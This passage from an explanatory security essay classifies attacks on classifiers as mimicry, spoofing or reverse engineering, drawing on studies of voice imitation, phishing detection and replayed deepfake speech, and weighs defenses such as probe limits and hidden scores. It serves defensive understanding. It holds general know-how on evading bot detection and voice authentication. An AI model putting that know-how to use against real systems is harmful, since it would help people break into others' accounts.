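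| Knowledge needed | Roughly what the system measures, and some samples of normal behavior | The features, one accepted input and one rejected input | None of the model, but a recording of the right person |
| Probes needed | 0 | 21 | 0 with a recording |
| Measure of success | Share of disguised bots accepted, provided they still do their job | How closely the learned line matches the true one, for the probes spent | Share of fakes that the whole system accepts |
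| Trace left for the defender | One ordinary-looking visit, or many similar ones if the attacker reuses the disguise | 14 rejections and 7 acceptances along two straight lines | One accepted login, perhaps with signs of a loudspeaker |

Mimicry and spoofing have zeros in the row for probes, but they can still take effort. Mouse movements are easy to collect, whereas a recording of one particular person saying a set phrase may be hard to get.

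### Attacks that fit two labels

Somebody who imitates the account holder's voice without equipment seems to be carrying out both mimicry and spoofing. *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification* (Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2019) uses "mimicry" in its title but discusses the attack as a form of spoofing, which it defines as masquerading as another user to gain access to that user's data.

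Their attack also uses a surrogate. The attacker runs a publicly available speaker verification system to find out which celebrities they already sound like, practices imitating one of them, and then tries a different system that gives no feedback. Six Finnish volunteers with no training in imitation tried this, searching a collection of 7,365 celebrities. The celebrities that the first system rated closest to a volunteer tended to be the ones the second system rated closest too.

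The imitation itself failed. The volunteers scored far below the real celebrities, and they scored lower when imitating the celebrities they most resembled than when speaking naturally. All six were amateurs, so their results can't show what a professional impressionist could do. Vestman and colleagues still consider the attack worth studying because natural speech lacks the processing artifacts that reveal synthetic speech.

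Speech researchers don't all define spoofing the same way. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) defines it as the use of speech generation against a speaker verification system, which excludes human imitators.

One way to settle such cases is to write down the false statement that the attack leads the system to accept. If the statement is that an input belongs to a normal kind, such as "this visitor is human" or "this program is behaving as usual", the attack is mimicry. If it names a particular person, source or object, such as "this speaker is the account holder", the attack is spoofing. Reverse engineering doesn't require the system to accept a false statement. Stage one correctly rejected 14 of the probes, and those rejections helped the attacker locate the boundary as much as the acceptances did.

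By this test, imitating the account holder's voice is spoofing, whether the attacker uses a loudspeaker or their own voice. The test also separates two attacks that an O'Reilly article on the security of predictive models groups as "impersonation", which it says people sometimes call mimicry. In the article's example, someone learns which characteristics earn a free room at a casino and falsifies their information to match. Passing as a typical big spender in this way is mimicry, but giving the name and membership number of an actual big spender would be spoofing.

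Phishing pages are harder to categorize because they involve both a person and a classifier. Ludl, McAllister and colleagues describe phishing as identity theft that combines social engineering with "web site spoofing" to trick a user into revealing confidential information. Sethi and Kantardzic also call look-alike pages spoofing, citing Huh and Kim's *Phishing Detection with Popular Search Engines* (2011), which shows a page that looks like Facebook but has an unrelated address. The visitor believes the page is Facebook, so the attack is spoofing with respect to the visitor.

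Huh and Kim's classifier sends a page's address to a search engine and uses two features, the number of results and the position of the address among them. Facebook's real address returned 2.34 billion results and came first, while the fake one returned three results and didn't appear in the ranking. The classifier doesn't examine the page itself, so the resemblance that fooled the visitor had no effect on it.

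To get past this classifier, a phisher would need an address that search engines treat like a legitimate one, which would be mimicry. One page can therefore deceive a person by spoofing a company and a classifier by mimicking ordinary websites. Sethi and Kantardzic's label correctly describes the attack on the visitor, but not an attack on the classifier in the paper they cite.

(Huh and Kim reported 98% accuracy for their best combination of algorithm and search engine, on about 100 test sites. They had tried four algorithms with eight kinds of search, so picking the best result probably made the method look somewhat better than it was.)

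Other detectors examine the identity a page claims. Xiang and Hong look for an inconsistency between a page's own identity and the one it imitates. The phisher can't easily remove the evidence because, as *GoldPhish Using Images for Content Based Phishing Analysis* points out, victims would notice a change to a well-known logo. The phisher has to keep the logo, just as an intruder has to keep the harmful system calls.

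If the system has both a matcher and a detector for fake speech, a single voice recording may also have to pass as the account holder's voice to the matcher and as natural speech to the detector. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) studied the second deception in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*. They played synthetic speech through loudspeakers and re-recorded it, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone.

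Their best detector had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the new recordings. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech. The detector still recognized nearly all the genuine speech, but it caught only 59.4% of the fakes from one speech generator, down from 100%. Adding noise to the original files made little difference, so recording had probably removed the traces the detector relied on.

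Here the re-recording makes a fake resemble natural speech, which counts as mimicry under the test, and the attacker uses the voice to claim a false identity. People call the whole attack spoofing because the attacker's goal is that identity, which seems reasonable as long as the defender measures both errors.

### Why probe limits don't stop mimicry

To defend against exploratory attacks that don't probe the classifier, Barreno and colleagues suggest keeping the training data secret, choosing features that are hard to fake and making the learned rule hard to guess. Against attacks that do, they suggest randomizing the classifier's answers, limiting feedback or sending false feedback.

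Mimicry from public samples and replaying a recording belong to the first group. Reverse engineering belongs to the second, as does the attack by Hwang and colleagues, although that attack aims to spoof an identity.

Suppose stage one blocks a device after five rejections. The attacker looking for the boundary receives a fifth rejection on the seventh probe and has to switch devices. The whole search produces 14 rejections, so three devices are enough. The limit is a nuisance to this attacker and might stop one who needs thousands of probes. It doesn't stop the bot that copied a typical person, because that bot passed on its first visit, and any limit strict enough to stop it would also stop every first-time visitor.

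A probe limit helps if the attacker is unsure which features matter, because they must then use probes to test their guesses. At stage two, a limit of five failed attempts would hinder Hwang and colleagues' 50-attempt attack but not the recording.

The O'Reilly article suggests limiting rapid predictions and requiring additional authentication to counter surrogate models. For impersonation, it suggests counting how many similar inputs arrive within some period, which could expose ten thousand bots that all score exactly 0.6 on both features.

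But many real people score about 0.6 on both features, so a bot that varied a little would be hard to tell apart from them. Comparing whole mouse paths would work better, since two people are unlikely to move a mouse in exactly the same way. Comparing whole voice recordings could likewise catch one that the system had received before, but not one used for the first time.

### Why hiding the model doesn't stop a recording

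Even if the defender keeps the voice matcher entirely secret and replaces it every night, each new matcher must still accept the account holder, so it will very likely accept a good recording of them too. The attacker doesn't need to know how the matcher works. Keeping the account holder's voice secret would help, but other people hear it every day.

Barreno and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with training data, which should represent the real world but also stay secret. In stage one, the defender can keep the training recordings secret, but the attacker can collect similar ones by asking a few people to move a mouse.

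Secret features are more useful against mimicry that copies only the features the attacker knows about. Barreno and colleagues describe Anagram, an intrusion detector that looks at sequences of bytes, typically three to seven long, and tests randomly chosen parts of each packet separately. The attacker has to make those parts look normal as well as the whole packet, without knowing which parts Anagram will choose. Similarly, a secret third feature in stage one might catch a bot that copied only click time and irregularity, but it would be much less likely to catch one that played back a person's complete mouse movements.

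Hiding scores defends against some spoofing as well as reverse engineering. An attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject" can't carry out Hwang and colleagues' attack as they describe it. But the scores have to be hidden from the attacker's software as well as from the screen. Hwang and colleagues note that servers often send a score with the decision even if the login page doesn't display it, and that an attacker who controls the device doing the check may be able to read the score from its memory.

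### Other defenses that carry over only in part

A random threshold at stage one doesn't stop the bot that copied a typical person, because that bot goes well past the boundary. Varying the voice threshold between 0.75 and 0.85 likewise wouldn't affect a recording that scores 0.93. Barreno and colleagues expect randomized answers to be appropriate in only a few situations, because an attacker who does more work can still get the information.

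The defender could reveal less by sending every visitor to stage two and giving a single answer for both stages. An attacker without a recording would always fail, without learning whether their mouse movement had passed stage one. But an attacker who opened an account and enrolled their own voice would reliably pass stage two, so each answer would again depend only on stage one.

A defense designed for the attacker's best move can miss an attacker who makes a worse one. Barreno and colleagues describe a classifier by Dalvi and colleagues that accounts for the possibility that an innocent-looking input is a malicious one changed just enough to evade detection. At stage one, such a classifier would treat visitors just past the boundary as suspicious. It would catch the bot at (0.45, 0.55), along with some real people in a hurry, but it would miss the bot at (0.6, 0.6), which changed more than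 it had to.

A defense against one attack may give no protection against the others. Liveness detection at stage two can stop a recording, but it does not check how a bot moves a mouse. Disagreement among decision trees exposed many disguised PDF files, but it probably would not expose a good recording, because several good voice matchers would tend to agree about it.

Training on the attack helps to some extent. When Müller and colleagues retrained their detector with the acoustic characteristics of the rooms and equipment used in the attack, its equal error rate on the re-recorded speech fell from 18.2% to about 11%. That is still high, and a real defender wouldn't normally know which room the attacker would use.

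Additional authentication doesn't depend on either classifier. If the system sends a code to the account holder's phone, an attacker can no longer get into the account with a recording alone. The code also makes it more expensive to open many accounts for probing. But a bot operator who registers an account with their own phone will receive the code, so the system still has to use mouse movements to tell whether the visitor is human.
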